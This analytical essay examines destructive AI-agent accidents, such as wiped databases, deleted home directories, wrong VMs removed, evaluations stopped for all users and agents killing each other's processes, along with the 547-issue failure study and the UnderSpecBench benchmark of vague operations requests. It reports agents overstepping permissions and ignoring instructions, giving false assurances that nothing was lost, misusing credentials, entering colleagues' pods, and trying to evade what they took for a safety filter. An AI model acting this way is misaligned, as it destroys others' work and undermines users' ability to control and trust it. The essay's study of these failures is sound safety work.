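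Better lookups would not have helped Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr. In July 2025 he was building a product with the agent of Replit, an online programming service, and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. @IT's Japanese article *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* reports that he repeated the instruction eleven times. The agent still wiped the production database, which held more than 1,200 records, after concluding that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

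According to that account, the agent disregarded the freeze rather than losing track of it. A long session can push an early instruction out of the context window, but it is unlikely that all eleven were lost. The freeze was also only a written instruction. The database did not block changes, so the freeze would hold only if the model followed the instruction every time.

It can be hard for users to tell whether the model or the harness failed. Crane's post cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. This looked like disobedience to the user, but a member of Cursor's team attributed it to a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to hold commands back. If that is right, fixing the software would help more than retraining the model.

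Press reports linked a partial AWS outage, also in December 2025, to Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. According to @IT, an engineer was using Kiro to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, the AWS tool that shows customers their spending. The agent, which had a human operator's permissions, judged it best to delete and rebuild the production environment, which took Cost Explorer down for 13 hours in one of the Chinese regions. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI.

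Overly broad permissions explain why nothing blocked the deletion, and they would have let a careless engineer do the same, but they do not explain why an agent with a small bug to fix would choose to delete the environment. If the press version is accurate, the agent acted on the right object and knew it was dealing with production, but did far more than the fix required. It may not have estimated how long customers would be without the service while it rebuilt everything. Amazon's reply does not settle this, and nobody outside the company can check it without the log.

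@IT took its summaries from a Docker series that sorts incidents between October 2024 and February 2026 into six categories. Docker makes software that isolates programs from each other and might prevent such accidents, so it has a reason to pick dramatic ones. Lists like this are useful for finding cases but not for estimating how often they happen.

### Slips, and one disputed case

Several well-known deletions have less to do with misjudging the surrounding system. Users reported in 2026 that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted their home directories, the folders that hold a person's own files, and OpenAI called this an honest mistake. That description fits a slip, because any model has learned in training what a home directory is, and no extra information about the particular computer would have made deleting one seem reasonable. In December 2025, according to @IT, a user asked Claude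 Code to tidy the packages in an old project, and it ran a recursive delete command that covered the whole home directory, including the stored passwords. Tom's Hardware recounts another occasion when Claude deleted a developer's profile directory while trying to back it up, and attributed this to a typo.

A slip can become a context failure if the agent then misjudges the damage. In October 2026 a Windows user reported on GitHub, a site where many programmers keep code and report bugs, that he had asked Claude Code to analyse a machine-learning competition. According to CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026), Claude Code started helper agents, and one of them decided to delete the temporary files left over from the analysis, but its command contained an error and began deleting his personal files and projects.

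The deletion ran for about 50 minutes. When the user tried to stop it, he got a message that the task had stopped, but files kept disappearing. Claude Code then checked whether the main folders, such as Documents and Downloads, still existed. They did, so it concluded that nothing was wrong, although the folders were already empty. The user lost most of the 116 gigabytes, but he still had copies of some projects on GitHub.

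Both checks had the same fault as the valve indicator at Three Mile Island. They confirmed something related to the fact that mattered, but not the fact itself. A folder can exist but be empty, and a program can accept a request to stop while the process it started keeps running. If the user had been given correct information in the first few minutes, he could have switched off the computer and kept much of his work.

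In the same month, a finished season of the Swedish edition of the TV competition *The Challenge* disappeared from a server weeks before broadcast. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", not to AI. Its programme director had already denied that an agent acted independently, but also said it was unclear what had happened. Both sides agree that the backup system failed and that the raw footage survived, so the producers must edit the season again. An agent may have deleted the season on its own, or a person may have told it to. TV4 has not published its findings, and until it does, the case cannot count as evidence about agents.

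### The 547-issue study

A single report can show that a kind of accident happens, but not how it compares with others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) assembled the largest collection so far for *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* by searching the public bug reports (GitHub issues) of 13 language models and programming agents, including Claude Code. They excluded six other agent frameworks because those frameworks' issues were mostly ordinary software faults.

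The study started with 16,586 issues. Three open language models voted on whether to keep each one, and 789 received a majority. The first author and two trained annotators then read these and removed duplicates, setup errors, feature requests and bugs without real consequences. That left 547 confirmed failures, 3.3% of the original issues.

The first author drew up a list of failure types from 185 earlier research papers and revised it while reading 118 of the issues. The two annotators learned the scheme on 100 shared issues, then labeled test sets of 30 and 39 issues on their own. Their agreement with the first author, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 and 1.00, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The three labeled the rest independently and discussed disagreements until they were unanimous. The final scheme has 33 types. An issue can have several, and the nearly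 one thousand labels average almost two per issue.

| Label | Issues | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassed an access limit | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% |
| Environment corruption | 24 | 4.4% |
| *Consequence:* system degradation | 411 | 75.1% |
| *Consequence:* data loss | 170 | 31.1% |

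A destructive operation permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorisation. Contextual forgetting means that the agent lost track of the state of its workspace or of limits set earlier in the session. Environment corruption is damage that stops the computer or the deployment process from working. One issue can have several labels, so adding the 134 to the 89 does not give the number of accidents. Al Hasan and Biswas once add overlapping counts themselves, combining three labels to report 189 "incidents" of deception, fabrication and false assurance.

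They rated 326 of the failures, nearly 60%, as high or critical. Critical, the top grade, means immediate and irreversible harm, but its two examples are very different. In one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and compromised 23 days of work. In the other, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent did not check the size of the data, the prices or what already existed. It chose a $375-a-month database for 35 megabytes of data and created services the developer already had. He found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

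That agent deleted nothing, and every command worked. It was still a context failure on a control plane, and the agent could have found each missing fact with one query. Cases like this rarely make the news, so readers may think that context failures always involve deleted databases.

Another issue describes a near miss. An agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file, concluded that a live website's login system was broken, and proposed deleting the working code and rebuilding it. Checking the website's current code would have corrected the error. Stale notes are a risk of writing down facts about a system for agents to read, a practice meant to help them.

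Al Hasan and Biswas also assigned causes, some of which correspond to the three ways an agent can lack a fact. In 244 issues the agent had an instruction but gave it too little weight, so it knew the fact and disregarded it. In 134 it relied on general knowledge from its training instead of examining the system, and in 105 it failed to retrieve the current state of the project. Most of those facts were probably available. None of the causes covers information the agent had no way of obtaining. Such cases may be rare, but even common ones would be hard to identify from bug reports, because users writing them already know what the agent missed and can seldom tell whether it could have known.

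The assigned causes are also less reliable than the counts of what happened. Public issues rarely include a trace of the agent's steps, so the annotators mostly relied on the user's account. The study's explanation that a model's attention drifted away from a constraint is plausible, but nobody measured it. In a sample of 15 issues, the study attributes nine to the model and six to the software around it, and it describes this result as preliminary.

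These numbers do not show how often accidents happen, because users file issues when something goes wrong and rarely when a session is uneventful. The 547 failures might have come from a million sessions or a billion. This undercuts some of Al Hasan and Biswas's bolder claims, including that agents "rarely fail safely" and that the risk of catastrophe rises directly with an agent's freedom. They collected harmful failures, so their data would include almost no safe ones regardless of how agents usually fail, and they acknowledge that it cannot be used to estimate the probability of failure on any task. Over 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration, which may mean that these tasks are more dangerous or just that people mostly use agents for them.

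Comparisons within the collection are somewhat more reliable. Of the failures in bug fixing, 65.1% were rated high or critical in severity, as were 68.4% of those in setup and configuration, while more than half of those in documentation and optimisation were rated lower. Reporting habits could partly explain this difference if people who ask for documentation are quicker to report minor problems.

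The count for contextual forgetting did change over time. It peaked at 22 labels in September 2025 and then fell every month, to five in January 2026. The paper suggests that longer context windows may be the reason, but the issues do not record model versions consistently enough to test this. The collection ends in January 2026, several model generations ago, and the accidents of July and October 2026 suggest that newer models still make mistakes about what is live and what is linked.

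For shared infrastructure, the collection has a more serious gap. None of the 33 types separates damage to other people's systems from damage to the user's own files, and most of the examples involve a single developer's project. Companies that let agents work on large shared systems tend to handle accidents internally. The people harmed there also have little reason to file a report. If an agent ends a colleague's training run, as in Ana's case, the colleague finds that the job stopped overnight. He may never learn that an agent was involved, and he is unlikely to look for the issue list of a program he doesn't use. The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club accidents became public because the person who ran the agent also lost the data.

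## Accidents reported by AI developers inside their own systems

Anthropic and OpenAI run their newest models as agents on their own clusters, which many employees share. If an agent stops another employee's computing job, the company employs both that employee and the person who ran the agent, and it keeps the logs. In 2026, both companies published accounts of some of these accidents.

### What the companies record and publish

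The fullest account of such accidents is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), they use it for research, model training and security work, sometimes with little human involvement, and automated monitoring reviews its sessions afterwards.

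Before giving staff the model, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours, partly to check that it would not damage internal systems. The tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in monitored use. Anthropic explains that its automated tester has trouble imitating very long sessions, and that the worst actions are too rare to turn up in a small sample. A test environment also contains none of colleagues' computing jobs unless someone adds them. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its tests also missed some unwanted behaviour, in a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and that it paused internal access while it built better tests.

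The companies can see from their logs what an agent had in its context when it acted, which Crane's post about PocketOS doesn't show. But most published accounts are summaries a few sentences long, and the companies choose which ones to publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found Anthropic's August 2026 report moderately reassuring, assuming the company had not left out the worst without saying so.

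The selection probably also favours accidents in which the agent knew it should act differently, so the cases that the companies present as misalignment are likely to overstate how often this happens. Anthropic leaves "honest mistakes" out of the risks it assesses, and OpenAI's monitor checks for misalignment, which roughly means behaviour that goes against what users and developers want. Both could leave out an agent that stops a colleague's job because nobody recorded whose it was. Simple failures to look something up may also be reported under another heading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which Claude risked disrupting a meeting without checking its own memory, which contained a solution. Anthropic lists this among the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, separately from its alignment findings.

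### One evaluation stopped, and all the others with it

A researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation (an automated test of a model) that was running on a server and no longer produced useful results. The agent used a method that took down all similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. Anthropic describes the evaluations as costly, but its account does not include the command or the amount of work lost.

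This incident happened on a real server, but apart from the warnings it resembles the example of Ana's stalled job, and the agent's action was too broad in the same way. The agent could presumably have listed the evaluations before stopping them, since a command that stops all of them has to find them.

Whether the agent knowingly disregarded the danger depends on the content and timing of the warnings, and the published account fits three explanations. The researcher may have written that other people's evaluations were running on the same server, while the agent believed that its command would reach only one. In that case it lacked a fact that it could have checked. Alternatively, the agent may have seen that the command matched every evaluation and run it anyway, in which case more information would not have helped. It may also have lost track of the warning during a long session. OpenAI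 found that its own models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour within bounds for longer.

Anthropic classifies this accident as recklessness, its term for cases where a model appears to ignore stated or common-sense constraints. In ordinary English, the word suggests that someone saw a risk and took it, but Anthropic says its use of the term does not generally imply anything about the model's internal reasoning.

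Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity in similar cases with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to accompany a recognisable concept. While early versions of Mythos Preview took destructive or overeager actions, features associated with danger or rule-breaking were often active, even when the model's written reasoning mentioned neither. This supports the view that agents sometimes detect that an action is a transgression and take it anyway.

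It is weaker evidence about the stopped evaluations, because Anthropic's account of that accident includes no such reading. A feature for dangerous commands may also be active because the command is dangerous in general, which any model learns in training, rather than because the agent knew whose work it was about to stop. The features made a destructive action more likely in some contexts and led to caution or refusal in others.

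In another experiment, Anthropic took real internal sessions that had ended in a destructive action, cut each one off just before that action, and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there. The model was generally less likely to take the destructive action if it reasoned first. Reasoning adds no new facts about the server, so at least some of these sessions already contained enough information to make the model more careful. A required pause before deleting anything might have helped an agent in that position, but better records would have done little.

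### Three virtual machines the user did not name

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised an agent running the model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware), which the card calls machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent looked for them in one namespace, a section of a shared system with its own set of names, and could not find them. It substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed their active processes and force-removed their worktrees, which are working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone. It stopped after the user objected.

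This is a clear case of a wrong target. The agent looked up the names, and the result showed that one of its assumptions was wrong. The machines might have been in another namespace or already deleted, or the user might have mistyped the names. The agent could have found out by searching further or by asking the user, who was evidently following the work closely enough to object.

Active processes on the substitutes were a further warning that somebody might be using them. Git also refuses to remove a worktree with uncommitted changes unless the command includes a force option. The agent may have included that option from the start and never seen a refusal.

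OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding work mostly to overeagerness to complete the task and to reading instructions too permissively. In the second case, the model assumes an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. Overeagerness fits the accident described here well, since a less eager model would have reported that the machines were missing.

Permissive reading explains the deletion of machine 5 less well. The user had not forbidden it, so a permissive reader might have thought it was allowed, but that does not explain why the agent would count it as doing the task. The agent most likely mistook machine 5 for one of the machines the user meant, much as agents in the tests by Ji and colleagues filled in vague references with whatever was nearby. Training a model to read permissions strictly would not correct that mistake, because an agent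 that has confused the two machines believes it has permission. Permissive reading better explains another of OpenAI's examples, in which a user asked the model to keep a data-processing job running and the model used stored credentials that the user had not authorised it to use.

OpenAI also suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributes to such actions, and has seen stronger effects when standing instructions emphasise persistence. This may be compatible with Anthropic's finding that reasoning makes destructive actions less likely, because thinking about a deletion before making it is different from working hard to find a way past every obstacle. An operator who writes "do not stop until the cleanup is complete" in an agent's instructions may be encouraging it to look for ways past obstacles.

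### A command to end every process

After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more misbehavior than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity.

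In one of the missed actions, the model issued `kill -9 -1`, which immediately ends every process the user is allowed to end, without letting any of them save data. Many of the model's `find` processes, which search for files, had become stuck, and every shell command was hanging. The `kill` command would have applied to a whole pod, a group of programs that Kubernetes runs together as one unit. According to OpenAI, it timed out and did not execute.

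The agent needed to end the stuck searches, so this would have been an overscope. Unlike in the other accidents, the agent probably could not have listed the processes or their owners, because every shell command hung. It would probably have known what else was running only if earlier output had shown it. A rule that an agent must list processes before killing any would have left it waiting for the list. It could still have stopped and told the user that the shell was stuck.

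Whether "low severity" is the right grade depends on what else was running in the pod, which OpenAI does not describe. If the pod held only the agent's own work, the command would have caused little more than a restart. If other programs shared the pod, only a timeout prevented an accident, and the timeout was quite possibly caused by the same fault that had led the agent to issue the command. OpenAI cautions that the replays reconstruct the original environments imperfectly, so this is somewhat weaker evidence than an accident in live use.

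In another case on the same list, a model noticed that a previously live resource was missing and began logging in to other live pods in its owner's namespace. It also tried and failed to enter other employees' pods. OpenAI saw no good reason for any of this. The model may have been trying to find out what had happened to the resource, which a careful agent should usually do. But investigating on a shared system can intrude on other people's work, and the model could have avoided this by asking the owner.

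### Agents in one directory

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that agents running Mythos 5 had killed other agents' processes while working on mathematics problems. A fault in the harness sometimes started several agents in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and an API rate limit. Many of them killed agents that shared their resources and tried to keep their own processes from being killed. Some wrote background scripts to end duplicate processes. Anthropic had observed this in only one instance, though it involved many agents.

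The agents were competing for requests under a shared limit, so each request by one left fewer for the others. When other agents killed their processes, some agents wrongly assumed that a safety filter had done it because of words in their reasoning.

Other agents may have made a simpler mistake. An agent that finds a second copy of its program running in what it takes to be its own directory could easily conclude that the copy is left over from an earlier run. A list of processes would show the copy but might not show who owned it, as with twelve unlabelled jobs under one account. The agents were there together by accident, so probably no one had told them about each other, and they may have had no way to find out whose copy it was.

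Ignorance explains only part of the agents' behavior. Some of those that wrongly believed the filter was killing their processes tried to avoid it, so they were willing to resist something they took for a safeguard. Telling them about the other agents would have corrected their mistake without changing that willingness.

Anthropic later created a similar conflict on purpose, in experiments it described in August 2026. Several agents worked on the same migration, but each was told to use a different target language and did not know at first that the others existed. Over four hours, all the models tested quickly and wrongly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and repeatedly killed competing processes. Some did explain their goals to each other and coordinate.

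Kanchi's agents, by contrast, had written assignments and interfered only when the prompt listed hostile actions. The experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that an agent may need to know both that other agents are present and which resources belong to them. In a separate search for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum for coordination and a virtual machine each, which left far fewer shared resources for them to compete over.

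### How often it happens

Anthropic counted "a few dozen" significant incidents in internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. They include information leaks, misuse of credentials and damage to other people's computing jobs. Anthropic does not give a number of sessions with the count, so it can't be turned into a rate. The closest available figure covers only attempts to get around restrictions, which monitoring found in less than 0.01% of completions.

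If a completion is a single response from the model, a long session can contain hundreds of completions. At 300 per session, a rate of 0.01% would mean that up to 3% of sessions include such an attempt. The true share could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and the attempts probably cluster in a few difficult sessions.

Separately from its scored tests of destructive actions, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its own internal work. It had both models continue the opening parts of real sessions and used a monitor to grade the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol reached this level more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as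 low. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached level 4, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

Giving both models the same starting points avoids a problem with user reports, since people may give newer models harder tasks. But another model had to simulate the results of the agents' commands. When a judge model compared simulated sessions with the originals, it picked the simulated one as real 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The simulator had the exact state of the code, but it's less clear how well it could reproduce who else was using a machine, which is the information that matters most in a context failure.

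A lower accident rate per action may not mean fewer accidents overall. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model at the time and judged even early versions less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6. But it also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and watch it less closely. The improvement did not continue with its successor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic found took reckless or destructive actions somewhat more often than Claude Opus 4.8, another recent model.

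In 2026 some agents under test also acted on real outside systems because of a misconfigured test environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" that August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That rating covers much graver dangers than a colleague's lost evaluation, so it does not measure how often agents damage shared systems. More relevant here, Anthropic urged outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

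## A controlled test of vague operations requests

An accident report describes one request and one outcome, so it can't show whether a clearer request would have prevented the damage. Ji and colleagues tested this with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that gives an agent the same job in the same surroundings many times and changes only the wording of the request. The jobs are routine operations work, such as deleting a stale branch, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. None of the requests is malicious, and nobody plants false information.

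### The tasks and their wordings

The benchmark contains 69 jobs, which Ji and colleagues call task families. Each is based on a public source, such as an accident report, a published security flaw or a tool's documentation. Some are only loosely related to their source. The task of deleting stale branches (old lines of development in a code project) cites GitLab's 2017 deletion of its production database, and many others cite only a manual page.

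For each family, they wrote one fully explicit request by hand and generated 31 more by swapping parts of the sentence. Three properties vary:

- Intent clarity has four levels and covers how plainly the request states the action. At the higher levels the request loses its context and gains hints that the system is in production.
- Target certainty also has four levels. The request gives a full, unique name at one end and a phrase that fits several objects at the other.
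- Blast radius has two levels. The request places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

Each family has 32 wordings (4 × 4 × 2), for a total of 2,208 prompts. The three properties come from an access-control model published by NIST, the US standards institute, in which permission depends on the action, the object, the environment and the person asking. UnderSpecBench keeps the person asking the same in every prompt.

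Each run takes place in its own container, an isolated environment with restricted network access. Git, `make` (a tool that builds programs) and ordinary file commands are real. Package managers are real except for the few commands that change something, which are simulated. Services too heavy for a container, such as Kubernetes, are replaced with mocks, which accept the same commands as the real service and return matching output but have no servers behind them.

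The agents in UnderSpecBench could take any action without approval. Some developers run agents this way too. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down, although their machines held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents deleted production tables during debugging, but no harm followed because both were temporary tables that the developer had just made. Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this mode a classifier reviews shell commands instead of a person. UnderSpecBench had neither kind of review.

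### One request, from clear to vague

In one task family, the agent is asked to delete a preview route. A route is a rule that sends requests for a web address to a particular service, and a preview route sends them to a trial version. The task is based on an engineer's account of accidentally deleting a production entry point.

Suppose the system has four routes. Customers use `checkout` and `docs`. The trial behind `preview-a` has ended, but another team still uses `preview-b`. The requests below are invented to show how the method works.

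| What changes | Request |
|---|---|
| Nothing: fully explicit | "Delete the route preview-a in the development cluster. Its trial has ended." |
| Target less certain | "Delete the preview route in the development cluster. Its trial has ended." |
| Target vague | "Delete the old one in the development cluster. Its trial has ended." |
| Intent vague | "We're probably done with the route preview-a in the development cluster." |
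| Larger blast radius | "Delete the route preview-a on the shared production gateway. Its trial has ended." |

Before each run, a script restores the starting state. After the run, a scoring program compares the final state with the starting state, using changed files, command logs and recorded effects on the services. It has a list of the objects the agent should change and a list of everything that must stay the same. The program follows fixed rules, so no model has to judge whether an action did harm.

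The program checks three things about each run: whether the agent carried out the intended action on the intended object, whether it acted on any other object, and whether it went beyond the smallest scope the job required. If the agent deletes `preview-a` and changes nothing else, the run is a safe success. If it deletes `preview-b` instead, that is a wrong target, and also an overscope because `preview-b` belongs to another team. Deleting every route with "preview" in its name also counts as both, even though `preview-a` is among them. If the agent deletes `preview-a` and needlessly restarts the whole gateway, the only error is an overscope. If it asks which preview the user means and stops there, all three checks are negative and the run counts as one without action.

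### How vague targets change the result

Agents acted in 70.9% of runs when the request fully named the target and in 59.5% when it was vaguest. Among those runs, safe success fell from 67.9% to 8.6%, wrong-target actions rose from 9.6% to 75.1%, and overscope rose from 31.4% to 87.0%. Multiplying each of these rates by the share of runs in which agents acted gives the outcomes per hundred requests. An overstep is a wrong-target action, overscope, or both.

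| Outcome per 100 runs | Target fully named | Target vaguest |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 48 | 5 |
| Overstep | 23 | 54 |
| No action | 29 | 41 |

The test's design guaranteed some of the fall in safe success. If "the old one" fits four routes and nothing in the container shows which the user meant, an agent that picks at random will be right a quarter of the time at best. The 59.5% figure is more informative because it measures how often agents picked at all, when they could have asked the user, who knew the answer.

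Asking would not have led to a safe success, however, because the benchmark records a question as a run without action. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) used 500 real reports of software faults to test what happens when a model can get answers to its questions. Most models asked questions that drew out the relevant details, but Llama 3.1 70B did not get specific enough answers. More capable models gained less from the exchange.

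The scoring program counts many actions as both a wrong target and an overscope. When the target was fully named, 32.1% of actions overstepped. Subtracting the 9.6% that hit a wrong object leaves 22.5% that were only too broad or too destructive. With the vaguest targets, the same subtraction leaves 16.3%. The steep rise in overscope with vaguer targets therefore comes from wrong-target actions that are counted twice. Ji and colleagues recommend naming the exact resource as the easiest precaution for users. This should greatly reduce wrong targets, but on these figures more than a fifth of actions would still be too broad or too destructive.

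Vague intent was less harmful, though among runs where the agent acted, safe success still fell from 50.9% at the clearest level to 29.4% at the vaguest, and wrong-target actions rose from 31.9% to 50.4%. An agent can often work out what a loosely worded request is for if only one object fits the description.

Agents violated at least one boundary in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs. The study's best-known figure, 55.8 to 67.8%, counts only the runs in which the agent acted. The paper's introduction describes it correctly, but the abstract presents it as a share of all runs. DeepSeek-v4, for example, acted in 83.0% of its runs and violated a boundary in 46.3% of them all, or 55.8% of those in which it acted.

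Even the corrected range depends on the mix of wordings. Only a quarter of the prompts name the target fully, and nobody knows how often real requests do, so the comparison between clear and vague wordings is more useful than the average.

The combined figures also give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge without saying how much. All five pairs of model and harness were supposed to run the same 2,208 prompts, so each should supply a fifth of the runs. If the other four pairs contributed equally, DeepSeek-v4 must have supplied about 44% of the runs to produce the published averages. Since it also acted most often, it would account for more than half of the actions behind the rise from 9.6% to 75.1%.

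### The weak effect of blast radius

An agent should take more care when a mistake would do more harm, but the agents hardly did. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. When they acted, they succeeded safely in 42.4% of runs on contained systems and 43.0% on shared or production ones. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% of runs on contained systems to 1.0% on shared or production ones.

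A good agent will usually delete a production route if the user names it and asks for it to be deleted. It should hold back when a request is both vague and dangerous. The published result averages over clear and vague targets, so agents may be more cautious with vague requests than the average suggests, but not by much. If the entire 1.5-point drop came from the vaguest quarter of the requests, and agents acted equally often on the rest, the drop within that quarter would be only six points.

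The combined figure hides some variation. Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, acted in 60.0% of contained cases and 55.0% of shared ones when it ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness. DeepSeek-v4's rates were 83.1% and 83.0%. In Claude Code, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions in 42.0% of contained cases and 47.1% of shared ones, a result that Ji and colleagues describe as flat.

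A flaw in the design makes it harder to conclude that agents ignore danger. Hints about production appear in both the blast-radius wordings and the higher levels of intent clarity. Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode acted in 60.9% of runs at the second level of intent clarity but only 30.7% at the third, and it showed a similar drop in Claude Code. Either the production hints or the vaguer wording may have caused the drop. DeepSeek-v4 barely reacted to either, acting in 82.7% of runs at the second level and 81.0% at the third.

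Also, only the wording of the requests in the test indicated danger. A request might mention the production gateway, but the container held the same files and services as it did without that mention. The agents had the warning in their context and acted much as they would have without it, so repeating it would probably not help. The test does not show how they would respond to signs of shared use in the system itself, such as live traffic on the route.

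### Bounded objects and shared control planes

Ji and colleagues sort the tasks into nine groups by what the agent has to change. In seven groups, the agent changes a bounded object, meaning one definite thing such as a branch, a bug report, a build folder or a stored package. The other two groups cover running systems, where the agent has to work through a shared control plane.

| Type of task | Overscope | Safe success |
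|---|---|---|
| Seven groups with bounded objects | 14.4–37.6% | 24–35% |
| Deployment and traffic | 59.8% | 16.6% |
| Infrastructure, capacity and monitoring | 77.2% | 12.6% |

Deleting a temporary branch removes one item from a list and leaves the other branches unchanged. To silence one alert, an agent has to write a condition that describes which alerts to mute. If the condition is slightly too general, it also mutes alerts that other teams rely on. Shortening the storage time for debugging logs carries a similar risk if the same setting also governs other logs. In the alert and log tasks, the user asks for a local change, but the agent can make it only through a mechanism that other services share.

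This explanation fits the accident at Anthropic in which an agent asked to stop one evaluation took down all similar ones. But it probably isn't the whole reason for the difference. Agents were also less inclined to stop on the systems where a mistake spreads furthest, and acting more often raises the overscope rate by itself. The percentages in the table are shares of all runs, so adding safe successes to overscopes gives a minimum for how often agents acted. That minimum is 76% for deployment and traffic and about 90% for infrastructure, compared with an average of roughly 65% for the whole benchmark.

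The comparison is also less controlled than the one between wordings. Ji and colleagues compared different jobs done with different tools, rather than the same job done once on a bounded object and once through a control plane. The jobs involving branches and build folders mostly use real programs, while the Kubernetes tools for managing running services are mocks. The mocks are meant to reproduce the real commands, options and errors, but if any of them made the narrow way to do a job harder to find, that would have inflated overscope in just these two groups.

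The paper gives two different sizes for the infrastructure group. Its task list has seven families in the group, but its discussion of limitations mentions only three and calls the group's safe success "near-zero". Seven is probably correct, since the nine groups then add up to 69, and the other figure may be left over from an earlier draft. Even with seven, a single task with a debatable definition of "smallest scope" would make up a seventh of the result, and Ji and colleagues concede that a few of their definitions are debatable. One or two bad tasks would not erase the gap between 37.6% and 59.8%, but the exact figure of 77.2% deserves little weight.

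### When agents ask

Instead of acting, an agent might ask a question, refuse, or defer, which means ending with an analysis, a plan or a trial run that changes nothing. The table gives each of these outcomes as a share of all runs.

| Model and harness | Safe success | Overstep | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
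| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek-v4 had more safe successes and more oversteps than any other model because it acted on almost every request. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

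How often an agent asks the user questions depends largely on the model. Haiku 4.5 asked frequently in both harnesses, and DeepSeek-v4 almost never did. The harness also matters: Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking questions, whereas a model that hesitates in OpenCode does a trial run instead. They did not test this by removing the tool.

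The paper advises users to choose a harness with such a tool, but its results only partly support this advice. When Codex-5.1-mini moved from OpenCode to Codex, questions rose by 21 points, but oversteps barely changed, at 32.2% and 32.6%. Safe successes fell by about ten points and deferrals, or silent stops, by seven. Wrong-target actions rose from 20.3% to 24.3%. On balance, the extra questions replaced correct work and silent stops. A user would rather get a question than a silent stop, but the questions did not prevent damage, perhaps because the agent asked them in the wrong cases.

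Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. An agent that sees three branches fitting a description has an obvious question to ask. Making the intent vaguer had a less regular effect. Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, 33.9% and 63.1% at the next two, and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a very vague request leaves the agent with nothing specific to ask about, so it goes back to guessing or deferring.

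Other work suggests that a harness can improve the timing of agents' questions. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents asked few questions on simple programming tasks and more on complex ones. But a simple task, such as deleting a shared storage volume, can still be dangerous.

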